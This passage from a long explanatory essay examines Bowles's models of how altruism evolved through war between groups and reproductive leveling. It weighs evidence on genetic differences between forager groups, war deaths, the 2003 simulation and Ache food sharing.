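The longer condition can be partly defended. Groups of 32 adults would differ a little by chance even if they drew their members from the same pool of people. Geneticists often correct F_ST for the chance differences that come from sampling a limited number of people, and Bowles notes such a correction for the !Kung estimate. A corrected figure understates how much real groups of 32 differ. If all his estimates were corrected this way, adding the chance differences back would raise the left side of the condition from 0.082 to 0.117. This doesn't justify the b/n term, since extra food cannot add to the number of adults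 on a full site.

| Leveling rate needed when c = b = 0.05 | λ_A = ½ | λ_A = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No terms in 1/n | 77% | 53% |
| Bowles's longer condition, n = 32 | 64% | 32% |
| Luck of the draw added to F_ST, n = 32 | 66.5% | 33% |

The last row is close to Bowles's own result, though for a different reason. With λ_A at ½, the required rate is within half a point of his benchmark, which he gives as 0.66 in one place and two thirds in another. None of his inputs is precise enough to show which is higher. If F_ST already reflects the actual members of each group, the first row applies and the benchmark is ten points below the required rate.

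If the other inputs are right, the claim that altruism can spread at this cost is therefore secure for λ_A = 1 but doubtful for λ_A = ½. Without the extra terms and with two thirds of payoffs pooled, altruism can spread at costs up to about 0.035 if λ_A is ½ and 0.07 if it is 1. Bowles's higher estimate of k, 0.215, would support the claim for λ_A = ½, since the required rate is then 65 percent even without the terms in 1/n.

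### How different the groups were

The choice of F_ST matters more than the terms in 1/n. The next table omits those terms and gives the leveling rate needed for the same act with k = 1/7.

| F_ST | Where Bowles found it | λ_A = ½ | λ_A = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.007 | !Kung subpopulations | 98% | 96% |
| 0.042 | Aka villages within one group; Aboriginal Australian groups | 87% | 75% |
| 0.076 | Circumpolar peoples of Eurasia (the median) | 77% | 53% |
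| 0.170 | Native Siberian settlements | 41% | None |

Estimates of F_ST vary partly because they compare different sets of camps. Camps that share a language and intermarry differ little genetically, while camps from different language groups differ much more. Among the Aka, for example, F_ST is 0.042 between villages of the same group and 0.097 between villages drawn from the whole population. Bowles argues that the higher figures apply if most fighting crossed language boundaries. If bands mostly fought their neighbors and in-laws, the lower figures would apply, and altruism would need far more leveling.

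Some of the figures in Bowles's table also went through several steps. He converted the Siberian figure of 0.170 from a value of 0.45 on a different measure, using a formula that assumes migration and random genetic drift had reached a balance. His New Guinea estimate is based on 46 people.

He gave reasons to think the median is, if anything, too low for the Pleistocene, the period of repeated ice ages that ended about 11,700 years ago. In the later part of the period, average temperatures changed by as much as 8°C in under two centuries. Groups must often have collapsed, and small parties of survivors would have resettled the empty land. A few founders carry an unrepresentative sample of genes, so each resettlement would have made groups more genetically different. He also pointed to a chimpanzee subspecies with an F_ST of 0.102, whose history may resemble that of early humans.

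Langergraber, Schubert and colleagues (2011), in *Genetic differentiation and the evolution of cooperation in chimpanzees and humans*, used the chimpanzee comparison to argue against Bowles. They measured differences between groups in a larger sample of modern human populations, chosen to avoid some weaknesses of the earlier estimates. The human groups differed less than Bowles's figures suggested, and no more than chimpanzee groups do. Chimpanzees also kill members of neighboring groups at rates roughly comparable to those of humans. If war between genetically different groups made humans so cooperative, it should have made chimpanzees just as cooperative.

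Leveling could resolve this difficulty, because chimpanzees do not pool most of their food or limit each male to one mate. With the same F_ST and the same amount of fighting, a species that pools two thirds of payoffs can support an act of help that requires three times as large a sacrifice as a species without sharing can support. This addresses the comparison with chimpanzees but not the problem of the lower F_ST. With F_ST at 0.042 and λ_A at 1, for instance, the five percent act would already need more leveling than the benchmark provides.

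Ancient DNA has since provided a little direct evidence. Martin Sikora and colleagues sequenced the genomes of people buried about 34,000 years ago at Sunghir in Russia, in *Ancient genomes show social and reproductive behavior of early Upper Paleolithic foragers* (2017). They were not close relatives, and they seem to have found partners through a wide network, as living foragers do. This supports Bowles's use of modern foragers as a guide. But wide mating networks also keep neighboring bands genetically similar, and genomes from one site are not enough to determine how much distant groups differed.

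As Bowles discusses, the estimates in the table are also limited because they describe genes that are not under selection, whereas selection within groups works against a gene for altruism. In the very long run, it would remove the gene from every group and leave no differences between them. To see how long this takes, Bowles simulated nine groups with various starting shares of altruists and no contests. In most cases, F_ST rose at first. Altruists decline fastest in evenly mixed groups, so the groups diverge before they converge. The rise lasted tens of generations under strong selection and could last more than a hundred under moderate selection. Bowles expects groups to split or die out much more often than that, which would renew the differences.

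Splitting creates larger differences between groups when people of the same type leave together, as Hamilton had suggested. Suppose the founder of a new group wants companions of his own type and can identify them one time in ten, choosing at random the rest of the time. Bowles shows that even when the original group is very large, the two resulting groups differ as much, on average, as if chance alone had formed groups of 100. Yanomamo villages in the Amazon split along family lines. But family ties are easier to see than a disposition to altruism, and keeping out non-altruists burdens those who do it while benefiting everyone in the group.

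Another problem is that winners may have absorbed the women of defeated groups, bringing the losers' genes into the winning group. In *Conflict and social evolution*, Collins (2012) doubts that any warlike society regularly killed these women. Marriage between groups would add to the gene flow, and he struggles to see how groups could have stayed genetically different enough for group selection to work.

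The measured F_ST values come from peoples who married outsiders, so they already reflect some mixing between groups. In two of the populations, about 15 percent of marriages crossed group boundaries. Absorbing women from the losing group would also reduce the winners' advantage. If a quarter of the places went to descendants of the losers, that advantage would shrink by a quarter, and the required leveling rate would rise to 82 percent with λ_A at ½ and to 65 percent with λ_A at 1. The benchmark would then barely meet the requirement in the more favorable case. Bowles's supporting material mentions losers whom the winners assimilate, usually into inferior positions that reduce their fitness, but the model leaves them out.

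### How common war was

*Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?* (Bowles 2009) revisited the evidence on war with more data. Bowles examined 34 sources, set aside 14 that he judged unrepresentative, unreliable or inadequate, and excluded farmers, herders and hunters on horseback. He defined war as any event in which a coalition from one group tries to injure members of another, including ambushes and revenge killings as well as battles. Across 15 archaeological samples and eight ethnographic ones, war accounted for an average of 14 percent of deaths.

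The archaeological figures vary widely around the average, from zero at Gobero in Niger to 46 percent at a cemetery in Nubia, on the Nile. The figure for another Nubian sample from nearby is 3 percent. Ten of the 15 samples are less than about 8,500 years old, well after the Pleistocene. The five older ones average 18 percent, so they show no less violence than the later ones, but four of the five come from two places, Nubia and Ukraine.

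Bowles lists reasons the archaeological evidence could overstate or understate violent deaths. It could overstate them because mobile foragers often did not bury their dead, so cemeteries may represent a more settled way of life. Archaeologists may also find a violent burial more worth publishing than a peaceful one. The evidence could understate violent deaths because most bones are missing from most skeletons and many wounds never touch bone. When U.S. Army surgeons treated arrow wounds in the nineteenth century, fewer than a third of the arrows had struck bone.

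Archaeologists also cannot always tell whether a victim was killed by outsiders or by his own people, and the main challenge to Bowles's figures concerns this distinction. Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg (2013), in *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands and Implications for the Origins of War*, reviewed 148 lethal events in 21 societies of mobile foragers. A single person did the killing in more than half of them. Almost two thirds arose from accidents, quarrels between families, executions within the group or personal motives such as rivalry over a woman. Fry and Söderberg concluded that most were homicides and only a minority were war.

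Their count cannot be converted directly into a share of deaths, because a raid that kills ten people and a murder that kills one each count as one event. Nearly half of the events also came from one society, the Tiwi of northern Australia. Still, if the same pattern held in the Pleistocene, some of the injured skeletons in Bowles's tables are evidence of murder, which does not favor groups with more altruists. With λ_A at 1, halving the frequency of contests would raise the required leveling rate from 53 to 77 percent.

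Isabelle Crevecoeur and colleagues (2021), in *New insights on interpersonal violence in the Late Pleistocene based on the Nile valley cemetery of Jebel Sahaba*, re-examined the skeletons from the Nubian cemetery and found many wounds that earlier researchers had missed. About a quarter of the injured people had both healed and unhealed wounds, so they had survived one attack before suffering another. This recurrent violence supports Bowles on one point, because it is closer to the low-level conflict in his calculations than to a single massacre.

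Bowles infers frequent disasters indirectly, from slow population growth. Foragers can increase by more than 2 percent a year in good conditions, yet the human population hardly grew in the 100,000 years before about 20,000 years ago, so something must have killed large numbers of people from time to time. This fits the model, in which a contest can be a drought, but it is weak evidence for war. And a drought helps altruists only if groups with more of them survive it better, and slow population growth is no evidence of whether they did.

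In 2009 Bowles left leveling out of his equation and asked how costly an altruistic act could be and still spread. He estimated k as twice the share of deaths due to war, assuming that groups lose half their contests and that everyone in a losing group dies. With that share at 14 percent, k is 0.28, double the earlier benchmark and higher than the 0.215 he had reached in 2006 by counting casualties as well as land. He also raised λ_A to 2 for his main illustrations. These changes raised the contest advantage, 2kλ_A, to 1.12, from 0.14 or 0.29 in 2006. An act costing five percent could then spread without leveling.

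The higher λ_A is defensible. Bowles calculates that with a λ_A of 2, a group with ten percentage points fewer altruists than its opponent has an expected mortality only 1.5 times as high. But there is no way to estimate λ_A, and the importance of leveling depends on it. If altruists make a large difference in a contest, war could be almost enough on its own to support altruism this costly. If they matter as little as Bowles allowed in 2006, such altruism also needs a lot of leveling.

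His best regional data come from Arnhem Land in northern Australia, where genetic and mortality estimates exist for neighboring foragers. F_ST among seven groups there is 0.040. War caused about 21 percent of deaths among the Murngin, 10 percent among the Tiwi and under 5 percent among the Anbara. For very large groups and a λ_A of 2, the highest cost at which altruism could still spread is 0.069 for the Murngin, 0.033 for the Tiwi and 0.015 for the Anbara. The paper's text gives higher figures, such as 0.029 for the Anbara, because it includes the 1/n term for group survival, which roughly doubles each result. These higher figures are valid only if the F_ST estimate excludes chance variation due to small group size.

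### Boyd's question about origins

The anthropologist Robert Boyd wrote a commentary in the same issue of *Science* as the 2006 paper. According to a summary by the blogger Molly (2006), he called the comparison of leveling with redistributive taxes original and interesting, but asked whether genetic differences, the benefits of cooperation and leveling were the same for Pleistocene people as for today's foragers. Scientific American's *Love Thy Neighbor Evolved Out of Vicious Competition* quotes his main reservation. He thought it fair to use leveling to explain why altruism is stable in humans, but "whether it is sufficient to explain its origin is not yet clear."

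Boyd questioned the order of events. The benchmark leveling rate comes from people who already have language, norms about sharing and ways of dealing with those who break them. Other primates mostly lack these, and our distant ancestors presumably did too. If leveling depends on people being willing to make some sacrifice to uphold a rule, then the model assumes something close to what it is meant to explain. Boyd suggested that language or culture might have produced leveling, which then reduced the disadvantage of cooperating and let genes for cooperation spread. Bowles's paper is compatible with this sequence, since he too says that leveling requires advanced cognitive and linguistic abilities.

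With Bowles's 2006 inputs, no leveling and very large groups, altruism can spread if it reduces an altruist's fitness by less than about 1.2 percent when λ_A is ½, or 2.4 percent when λ_A is 1. Mild forms of help could therefore have spread before anyone shared systematically. A rule that pooled two thirds of payoffs would later have tripled the fitness loss at which altruism could still spread. Bowles adds that a few groups could have started the process, because a group in which nearly everyone is an altruist loses its altruists only slowly.

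The 2006 model does not explain where the sharing rule came from, because it treats the leveling rate as a fixed number, the same in every group. In the simulations Bowles published with Choi and Hopfensitz three years earlier, sharing rules could spread or disappear along with altruism.

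## How sharing rules and altruism evolve together in simulations

In the simulation that Bowles and colleagues published in 2003, groups can lose sharing rules as well as adopt them, and a rule that weakens its group may help a rival take the group's land. The simulation starts with no altruists and no sharing, and chance introduces both. Altruism passes between people only through genes, whereas an earlier version, which Bowles and Hopfensitz described in a working paper, also allowed it to pass through learning.

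### One generation of the model

The population consists of about 400 people in 20 groups of about 20. Reproduction is asexual, so each child has one parent. Every group has its own levy t and its own degree of segmentation s. In each generation the program runs through six steps:

1. Each person meets one groupmate. With probability s the groupmate is of the same type, and otherwise the program picks one at random. Payoffs follow the earlier examples, with a baseline of 10, a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2, and the group then applies its levy.
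2. The program fills the group's next generation one child at a time. A member's chance of being the parent equals that member's share of the group's total payoff.
3. With probability 0.001, a child takes a random type instead of its parent's.
4. Each member of the new generation moves to another group with probability 0.2 and follows the rules there.
5. Each group enters a contest with probability 0.25, and the program pairs up the groups that do. The group with the higher total payoff wins.
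6. The losers die. The winners fill the empty site with copies of themselves, and the doubled group splits at random into two, which both keep the winners' levy and segmentation.

Chance also raises or lowers each group's t and s in every generation. Nobody in the model proposes a rule or argues against one.

In the simulation, the two rules together lower a group's average payoff by ½(s² + t²). This reduction represents the weaker incentives under pooling and the variety that people miss if they mainly meet their own type. If p is the altruists' share of the group, the average payoff is 10 + p − ½(s² + t²). A levy of one tenth lowers the average payoff by only 0.005 units, so a group can begin sharing with little loss. A levy of one half lowers it by 0.125, so the group needs 12.5 percentage points more altruists to match a rival of the same size without rules. Complete pooling would lower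 it by 0.5, half of what universal altruism could add.

The group with the larger total wins, so group size matters too. Without rules, 20 altruists have a total of 220 units, as do 22 non-altruists. A group of 20 non-altruists that gains two more by chance through migration therefore gets the same advantage as if all 20 were altruists.

### What sharing and segmentation changed

Bowles and colleagues ran the simulation with both rules free to evolve, with only one free to evolve, and with both fixed at zero. The benchmark values are given in the steps above.

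| | Both rules fixed at zero | Both rules free to evolve |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of altruists at the benchmark values | 6% | 52% |
| Altruists' loss within groups, as a fraction of fitness | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Group size up to which altruists are a majority | 8 | about 22 |
| Migration rate up to which altruists are a majority | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Share of altruists if the chance of a contest is 0.3 | under 20% | over 80% |

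To see how the rules had this effect, they fitted Price's equation to the simulated data. Without rules, altruists' estimated loss was 0.102, close to the ten percent expected from a cost of 1 on a payoff of 10. Sharing alone lowered the loss to 0.080, and segmentation alone lowered it to 0.063. Since a levy at rate t multiplies the loss by 1 − t, the sharing result implies an average levy of about a fifth. Segmentation helps altruists more because, at these payoffs, a given level of segmentation s removes twice as much of the payoff gap as an equal levy t, at the same cost to the group.

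The rules hardly affected the advantage that altruists brought to their group, which was about 0.4 with or without them. Differences between groups also barely changed, with a ratio of between-group to within-group variance of 0.134 without rules and 0.132 with both.

The share of altruists stays constant when the variance ratio equals their loss within groups divided by the advantage they bring to their group. Without rules, this quotient was 0.252, almost twice the variance ratio, so altruists tended to decline and only a few remained. With both rules, it was 0.127, just below the variance ratio, and altruists averaged about half of the population.

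### Why altruism rises and collapses

There are large swings around that average. In one run that Bowles and colleagues show in detail, t and s both drifted upward between generations 100 and 150, and altruists multiplied. Between generations 532 and 588, altruists were very common and both rules declined. The altruists' share then fell sharply and recovered only after t or s had risen again by chance.

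Groups lose their sharing rules because a rule lowers payoffs by the same amount whatever the group's makeup, while its benefit is largest in evenly mixed groups. A levy of one fifth lowers payoffs by 0.02 units per member, so a group with that levy needs two percentage points more altruists to match a rival without it. In a group that is half altruists, their share falls by about 2.4 points per generation without pooling, or about 9.5 points over the average of four generations between contests. The levy prevents a fifth of that loss, or 1.9 points, so it almost makes up for the two-point disadvantage by the next contest and continues to preserve altruists afterward. In a group that is nine-tenths altruists, the loss is only about 0.8 points per generation, so the levy saves less than one point by the next contest, which is not enough to offset the same two-point disadvantage.

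Once altruists are common nearly everywhere, groups with low levies win more contests and their descendants inherit the low levies, so few groups soon share much. The remaining non-altruists then out-reproduce their altruistic neighbors by almost the full ten percent, and altruism collapses.

The rules also depend on the altruists. When Bowles and colleagues kept altruists out of the population, neither sharing nor segmentation evolved, because groups burdened by a rule with no altruists to protect lost their contests.

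In another experiment, the probability of a contest varied over time around an average of 0.25. Altruism stayed high around generation 21,000, when contests were frequent, and dropped sharply during quieter periods around generations 25,300, 27,000 and 29,600. Sometimes the drop came after a delay. After a burst of conflict near generation 28,500, altruists remained common for about 500 generations while contests became much rarer, probably because groups made up almost entirely of altruists lose them slowly. When the probability stayed below 0.2 for long enough, altruism collapsed.

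Groups with few altruists might also be less willing or less able to fight. Bowles and colleagues suggest that a population would then spend most of its history either with frequent war and many altruists or with little war and few altruists.

### How close the benchmarks are to the limits

Altruists make up a majority at the benchmark values, but the benchmark migration rate of 0.2 is close to the limit of 0.21 when both rules are free to evolve. Bowles and colleagues cite 13 societies in which an average of 22 percent of people migrated in each generation. They add that the true rate among bands may be somewhat higher, because the data describe units larger than a band. If so, typical foragers are slightly past the limit.

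The evidence on group size is more favorable to the model, at least for single bands. Bowles and colleagues chose a group size of 20 to match the median band. But everyone in the simulation reproduces, so a group of 20 corresponds to a community of about 60, including children and old people. A single band is therefore well below the limit of 22 breeders, but the five-band alliance that Bowles assumed in 2006 is above it.

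Whether the simulated frequency of contests is realistic depends on which of Bowles's later estimates is right. His 2006 benchmark of one contest in seven generations, or about 0.14 per generation, is lower than any value tested in the simulations and lower than the level at which altruism collapsed. His higher estimates of 0.215 and 0.28 are close to the simulation's 0.25.

Two features of the simulation may make it harder for altruism to spread than it really was. The altruists lose ten percent of their fitness, twice the loss from the act that Bowles considered in 2006. Groups also split at random instead of along family lines. Bowles and colleagues expect that altruism could survive in much larger groups if like-minded people stayed together, although they did not simulate this.

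The simulated differences between groups are realistic. A variance ratio of 0.132 corresponds to an F_ST of about 0.12. Chance alone produces about 0.05 of this in groups of 20, and the remaining 0.07 is close to 0.076, the median that Bowles later found for foragers. The advantage of 0.4 that altruists bring to their group implies that λ_A, the effect of altruists on survival in a contest, is a little over 0.8, which is between the two values Bowles tried in 2006.

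The time this takes is less reassuring. The benchmark mutation rate of one in a thousand is high for a single gene. At a rate of one in a hundred thousand, altruism still became common, averaging between 75 and 83 percent over runs of 100,000 generations, but it took off only between generations 17,150 and 25,855. At 25 years per generation, that is 430,000 to 650,000 years, whereas Bowles and colleagues want to explain what happened in roughly the first 100,000 years of modern human existence. They point out that the wait depends on how long a single group takes to accumulate enough altruists, and would be much shorter in a population with more than 20 groups. Early humans certainly lived in more than 20 groups, but they do not report how much this would shorten the wait.

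### How rules spread between groups

Rules spread only through conquest in the 2003 simulation. A real camp that shares its meat and does well can also spread its rule by founding daughter camps on empty land, taking in families from other camps, or being imitated by other camps.

The way a sharing rule spreads affects which genes spread with it. When a group grows or conquers others, its people multiply along with its rules, so genes for altruism spread with the sharing rule. Families who join a successful camp are less likely to carry those genes than its existing members, so the share of altruists in the camp falls. People who imitate a neighboring camp acquire only the rule. Wherever the rule arrives, though, altruists are at less of a disadvantage than before.

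Richerson and colleagues propose that learned rules can also select for cooperative genes directly, by changing how an act harms or benefits the person who does it. If a camp ostracizes people who hoard, for example, hoarders will probably leave fewer children there. This does not require genetic differences between camps, although the camp must somehow have arrived at the rule.

Richerson and colleagues consider the growth and replacement of groups relatively slow. Migration can cause faster change, because a group that keeps losing families weakens, and its leaders may adopt the rules of the group those families are joining. Imitation is especially powerful when influential people adopt the new practice early, since others tend to copy them.

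Groups may also find it hard to imitate each other. People may see that their neighbors are prospering without knowing which customs are responsible. The neighbors themselves may not fully understand how a complicated institution works, because different members know different parts of it. Distinct dialects and other signs of membership also help people to learn from their own group and ignore outsiders. These obstacles slow selection between groups through imitation, but they also preserve the differences between groups on which selection acts.

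### How often groups disappear

Peter Turchin's *The New Guinea Puzzle* describes the best-known measurements of group extinction, which come from New Guinea. In 1995 Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson calculated that 18 percent of clans among the Mae Enga, a highland people, died out in each 25-year generation. Across several New Guinean peoples the rate ranged from 1.6 to 31.3 percent, with a median of 16.7. In the 2003 simulation, a group faces a contest in a quarter of generations and loses half of these contests, so about 12.5 percent of groups die out in each generation, which is within the range measured in New Guinea.

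But defeat in New Guinea differs from defeat in the simulation. According to Turchin, when a clan loses a war, most of its members join other clans where they have relatives, so the clan disappears but its people survive. If they adopt their hosts' customs, their old clan's rules disappear but their genes do not. These extinction rates are therefore good evidence for selection on rules and much weaker evidence for selection on genes.

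Even rules would spread slowly at these rates. Suppose that one clan in ten has a better rule, that only clans without it go extinct, and that surviving clans refill the vacant places in proportion to their numbers. At the median extinction rate, the ratio of clans with the rule to clans without it would grow by a factor of 1.2 per generation. The rule would take about 24 generations, or 600 years, to spread to nine clans in ten. Since many extinctions would have nothing to do with the rule, the true time would be longer, though migration and imitation could shorten it.

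Turchin also notes that while clans often die out, whole cultural groups rarely do. If a Mae Enga clan destroys another with the same customs, the customs of the region stay the same. Conquest can change which rules are common only if the warring groups have different rules.

### Cultural and genetic differences

Customs differ much more between groups than genes do. *Culture rather than genes provides greater scope for the evolution of large-scale human prosociality* (Bell, Richerson and McElreath, 2009) compares cultural and genetic differences between neighboring populations. The cultural F_ST, calculated from answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes and beliefs, was about ten times the genetic F_ST.

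A tenfold difference in F_ST matters a great deal when F_ST is small. Without leveling, Bowles's condition requires the group advantage to be more than (1 − F_ST)/F_ST times the individual cost. That multiple is 199 if F_ST is 0.005 and 19 if it is 0.05.

Countries are a poor guide to the Pleistocene because governments and laws can make citizens more alike than members of a forager society would be. Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, studied herders in northern Kenya whose societies have no central authority and who raid each other for cattle. They asked 759 people from nine clans of the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana whether they agreed with 49 statements on topics such as raiding, punishment and family life.

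| Groups compared | F_ST | Group advantage needed, as a multiple of individual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Customs: Kenyan ethnic groups | 0.087 to 0.215 | about 10 to 4 |
| Customs: clans or territorial sections within one ethnic group | 0.002 to 0.058 | about 500 to 16 |
| Genes: 27 neighboring ethnic groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo | 0.002 at most | about 500 or more |

The genetic figure comes from a study that Handley and Mathew cite. It is far below the median that Bowles used in 2006.

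The table supports selection between ethnic groups on their customs, but it does not help explain the altruism in the 2003 model, because that altruism is genetic. It also adds to the difficulty about New Guinea. In Kenya, customs differ strongly between ethnic groups and much less between clans of the same group. If the same is true in New Guinea, the small groups that die out most often are the ones whose customs differ least.

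Handley and Mathew then tested whether people cooperate most with those whose customs resemble their own. They gave people 16 short stories in which someone could help or harm a stranger, for instance by sharing a well or stealing livestock. The stranger belonged to the same clan, another clan of the same people, or another ethnic group. People were less likely to approve of cooperation when the stranger's group had different customs. The predicted probability of approval nearly halved when the cultural difference between groups, measured as F_ST, rose from 0.05 to 0.15. Differences in norms about raiding predicted the answers best.

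One would expect this if competition between culturally distinct groups had shaped the norms. But the test relies on what people said was right, which may differ from what they do. Handley and Mathew found no significant effect of geographic distance once they took culture into account, but the correlation between distance and cultural difference was 0.93, so their effects are hard to separate. Causation could also run the other way, since groups that cooperate and mix may come to share customs.

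Contrary to the pattern, the Rendille approved of helping the Samburu more often than helping another Rendille clan, although their customs are closer to that clan's. The Rendille are few and militarily weak, and they depend on the Samburu's friendship. Handley and Mathew suggest that elders may have worked out this norm by deliberation. If so, a group can acquire a useful rule without selection between groups.

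### Whom people copy

Imitation raises a further difficulty because people may copy what benefits an individual instead of what benefits a group. In the earlier example, one group of ten has 8 altruists and the other has 2. With no pooling, the best-off people in either group are the two non-altruists in the first, who have 11.6 units each while their altruistic neighbors have 10.6. Someone from the poorer group who copies the most successful person will therefore copy a non-altruist. Pooling half of all payoffs narrows the gap, but the non-altruists are still ahead.

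Imitation spreads a rule more easily when everyone in the successful group follows it. If the whole camp shares its meat, an outsider looking for someone to copy cannot find a rich member who doesn't share. Boyd and Richerson modeled the spread of group-beneficial norms by imitation in 2002. In such models, each norm sustains itself once most people in a group follow it, so selection within groups does not work against the better norm. That norm can then spread even if groups are large and migration is common, as long as people adjust to the local norm faster than migrants arrive.

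A sharing rule does not fit this case perfectly, because some people lose by it. Suppose that a hunter earns 16 units in a camp where the average is 10. A levy of one half, shared equally, would leave him with 13. He is successful and influential, so others copy him, and he has good reason to oppose the rule even if he sees that the sharing camp next door is doing well. People like him may prefer to import rules that favor them, so a rule that spreads from a rich group to a poor one may have spread because it suited influential people and not because it helped the group.

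Handley and Mathew address a general version of this objection, that norms come from people who promote and enforce the rules that benefit them. In one Turkana area, cattle raids cause half of all deaths among adult men. Herders know this, and elders sometimes try to negotiate peace. Self-interest should then favor a norm against raiding anyone, yet the norms forbid raids on nearly a million other Turkana and encourage raids on other peoples. Handley and Mathew argue that competition between cultural groups explains this difference. They concede that they cannot tell from their data whether that competition produced the norms directly or shaped a human psychology that leads people to create them.

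### Later models

Gavrilets and Currie (2023) write in their review, *Mathematical Models of the Evolution of Institutions*, that there are still relatively few explicit models of how institutions evolve. Many of those that came after the 2003 model focus on how a group comes to have a rule at all, which the 2003 model leaves to chance.

In a 2021 model by Currie and others, group members choose the rule themselves by voting on how heavily to punish people who do not contribute to a common project. They look for the penalty that brings them the greatest net benefit. The model assumes that groups can already hold votes, although voting is itself an institution. Another 2021 model, by Gavrilets and Duwal Shrestha, combines bargaining within groups with imitation of more successful groups. It also includes the possibility that an elite changes the rules for its own benefit, which relates it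 to the objection about influential imitators.

Other models still center on war. Turchin and colleagues (2013) simulated the growth of large states without modeling individuals. Each society can have up to ten institutions that help it win battles and hold together a larger territory, and it loses an institution more easily than it gains one. Without competition between societies, the institutions never became more common. Rules also disappeared in the quiet periods of the 2003 simulation, but because they burdened groups rather than because of a built-in tendency to decay. A 2021 model by Bowles and others combines conflict between groups with rules that shift through many uncoordinated, partly random changes.

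Gavrilets and Currie recommend asking what function an institution serves. In the 2003 simulation, the only function of sharing is to protect altruists, so groups abandon it when nearly everyone is an altruist and never adopt it when nobody is. Foragers have other reasons to share food. A hunter who often comes home with nothing benefits from a rule that gives him food on those days, whether or not his neighbors are altruists. A camp with such a rule would therefore have reason to keep it through periods when the simulated groups abandon it.

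## Food sharing: how much is leveled and who enforces it

Foragers may keep sharing food for reasons unrelated to altruists, but how far sharing levels reproduction is a separate question. Bowles took his 2006 benchmark of two thirds from records of who ate whose food.

### Measuring the leveling rate

Forager leveling practices include monogamy, consensus decisions and restraints on ambitious people, but Bowles writes in *Group Competition, Reproductive Leveling, and the Evolution of Human Altruism* that nobody can estimate the effects of most of them. Food sharing is the exception, because an observer can record who brings food in and who eats it. The best-known records come from the Ache, hunter-gatherers of eastern Paraguay who began to settle at missions in the 1970s.

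Kaplan, Hill and colleagues (1985) published the early figures in *Food Sharing Among Ache Foragers*. Researchers joined families from a mission on nine foraging trips between October 1981 and May 1982. They could not weigh every portion while dozens of people ate, so each time they saw someone eating, they recorded the eater, the food and the person who had acquired it. Gurven, Hill and Kaplan (2002) reanalyzed the data in *From Forest to Reservation*, relying mainly on the last four trips, which lasted 10 to 15 days and included 17 to 48 people. Their sample contains 5,609 of these observations.

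An Ache family, counted as a couple and its dependent children, gave other families an average of 80 percent of the food it acquired. The share was 89 percent for meat, 87 percent for honey, about 70 percent for fruit and palm starch, and 59 percent for insect larvae. When a family brought in food other than meat, it kept 1,500 to 2,000 calories and gave away the rest, even if it had found 20,000. The Ache had believed that a hunter who ate his own kills would lose his ability to hunt.

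Bowles weighted the foods by the calories they provided and got a sharing rate of 77 percent. He checked this against unpublished data from Gurven on five peoples (the Ache, forest Yora, Pilaga, Aka and Hiwi), which averaged 76 percent. Anthropologists may be more likely to measure sharing where there is a lot of it, so Bowles lowered the rate to 66 percent and used 33 percent as an alternative. He chose the size of both reductions by judgment because no data determine it.

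The share of food a family gives away is smaller than the equivalent levy, because the family gets back part of what it contributes. If seven families pool everything and divide it equally, each gets back a seventh of its own contribution, so a levy of 100 percent means giving away only 86 percent. By that standard, the Ache's 80 percent corresponds to a levy of about 93 percent, and Bowles's figure looks cautious.

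Under a levy, everyone draws the same amount from the pot, whatever they put in, but food sharing need not work this way. Suppose that in one month one family brings in 10 kilograms of meat and another brings in 6, and each gives the other 5. Together they give away 10 of their 16 kilograms, or 63 percent, which is close to Bowles's benchmark. The first family still ends up with 10 kilograms and the second with 6, so the sharing has not reduced the difference between them.

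It therefore matters whether families that give more also receive more, and among the Ache this depended on the food. On the forest trips, families that gave meat did not get more meat back from the particular families they gave it to. Among distantly related and unrelated families, those that ate more of another family's meat supplied that family with less, as expected if whoever had meat gave it to whoever had none. Sharing of other foods was more like an exchange. For each extra time one family ate another's food, the other ate the first family's food about 0.8 extra times. Because meat provided 78 percent of the calories on these trips, sharing probably leveled what people ate. The leveling was incomplete, since the families that acquired the most food also received somewhat more from others.

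By 1998, when Gurven and colleagues recorded food distributions at the Arroyo Bandera reservation, the Ache there were getting about 80 percent of their calories from crops. The 23 households gave away 87 percent of what they acquired, slightly more than families had on the forest trips. But in a third of the possible pairings, one household gave the other nothing during the study of about four months, compared with 3 percent on the forest trips. Families also gave more to those that gave to them, especially if they were close relatives. Sharing therefore probably leveled less on the reservation than in the forest, even though households gave away a larger share of their food.

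Another limitation is that the forest trips do not represent the larger Ache population, according to Gurven and colleagues (2004) in *Why Do Foragers Share*. People who shared with each other on the reservation were more likely to go foraging together, so the figures from these trips partly describe sharing among people who had chosen one another's company.

### From shared food to surviving children

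Bowles's model converts payoffs directly into children, so a two-thirds levy on food is also a two-thirds levy on fitness. The evidence that leveling food also levels fitness is much weaker than the evidence that food is leveled.

The Hadza of Tanzania were not among the five peoples in Bowles's average. Some earlier researchers had treated their big game as a common good that benefited a hunter's own family no more than anyone else's. Using data from 2005 to 2009, Brian Wood and Frank Marlowe reported in 2013 that hunters' households got significantly more of it than other households did. They estimated that the best hunters provided their families with three to four times as much food as average or poor hunters did. Under a levy of two thirds, one family could end up with three times as much as another only if its hunter brought in at least four times the camp average, so either Hadza hunters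 differ enormously in skill or the Hadza pool less than two thirds of their food.

Good hunters also tend to have more children. In a 2004 review, Eric Alden Smith compared data on the Ache, the Hadza, the !Kung, the Lamalera of Indonesia and the Meriam of the Torres Strait. In all five peoples, better hunters had higher reproductive success than other men after he allowed for age. This was true even of the Ache, who gave away nearly nine tenths of their meat. Better hunters may feed their own children better, receive help in return for meat, attract better partners, or be healthier men who would do well at anything. Smith could not rule out any of these explanations.

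In 2016, Christopher von Rueden and Adrian Jaeggi combined 46 studies of men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies. Status, measured by strength, hunting ability, wealth or political influence, had an average correlation of 0.19 with reproductive success, compared with 0.80 in other primates. Something seems to level reproduction among humans. But the correlation was not significantly different for foragers than for herders and farmers, which is surprising if wide sharing of food keeps it low.

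Wealth among foragers is less equal than people often assume. In 2010, a team including Smith, Hill, Gurven and Bowles estimated inequality in several kinds of forager wealth, among them hunting success, body weight, household goods and exchange partners. They found moderate inequality in most of these, and parents passed some of their advantages on to their children.

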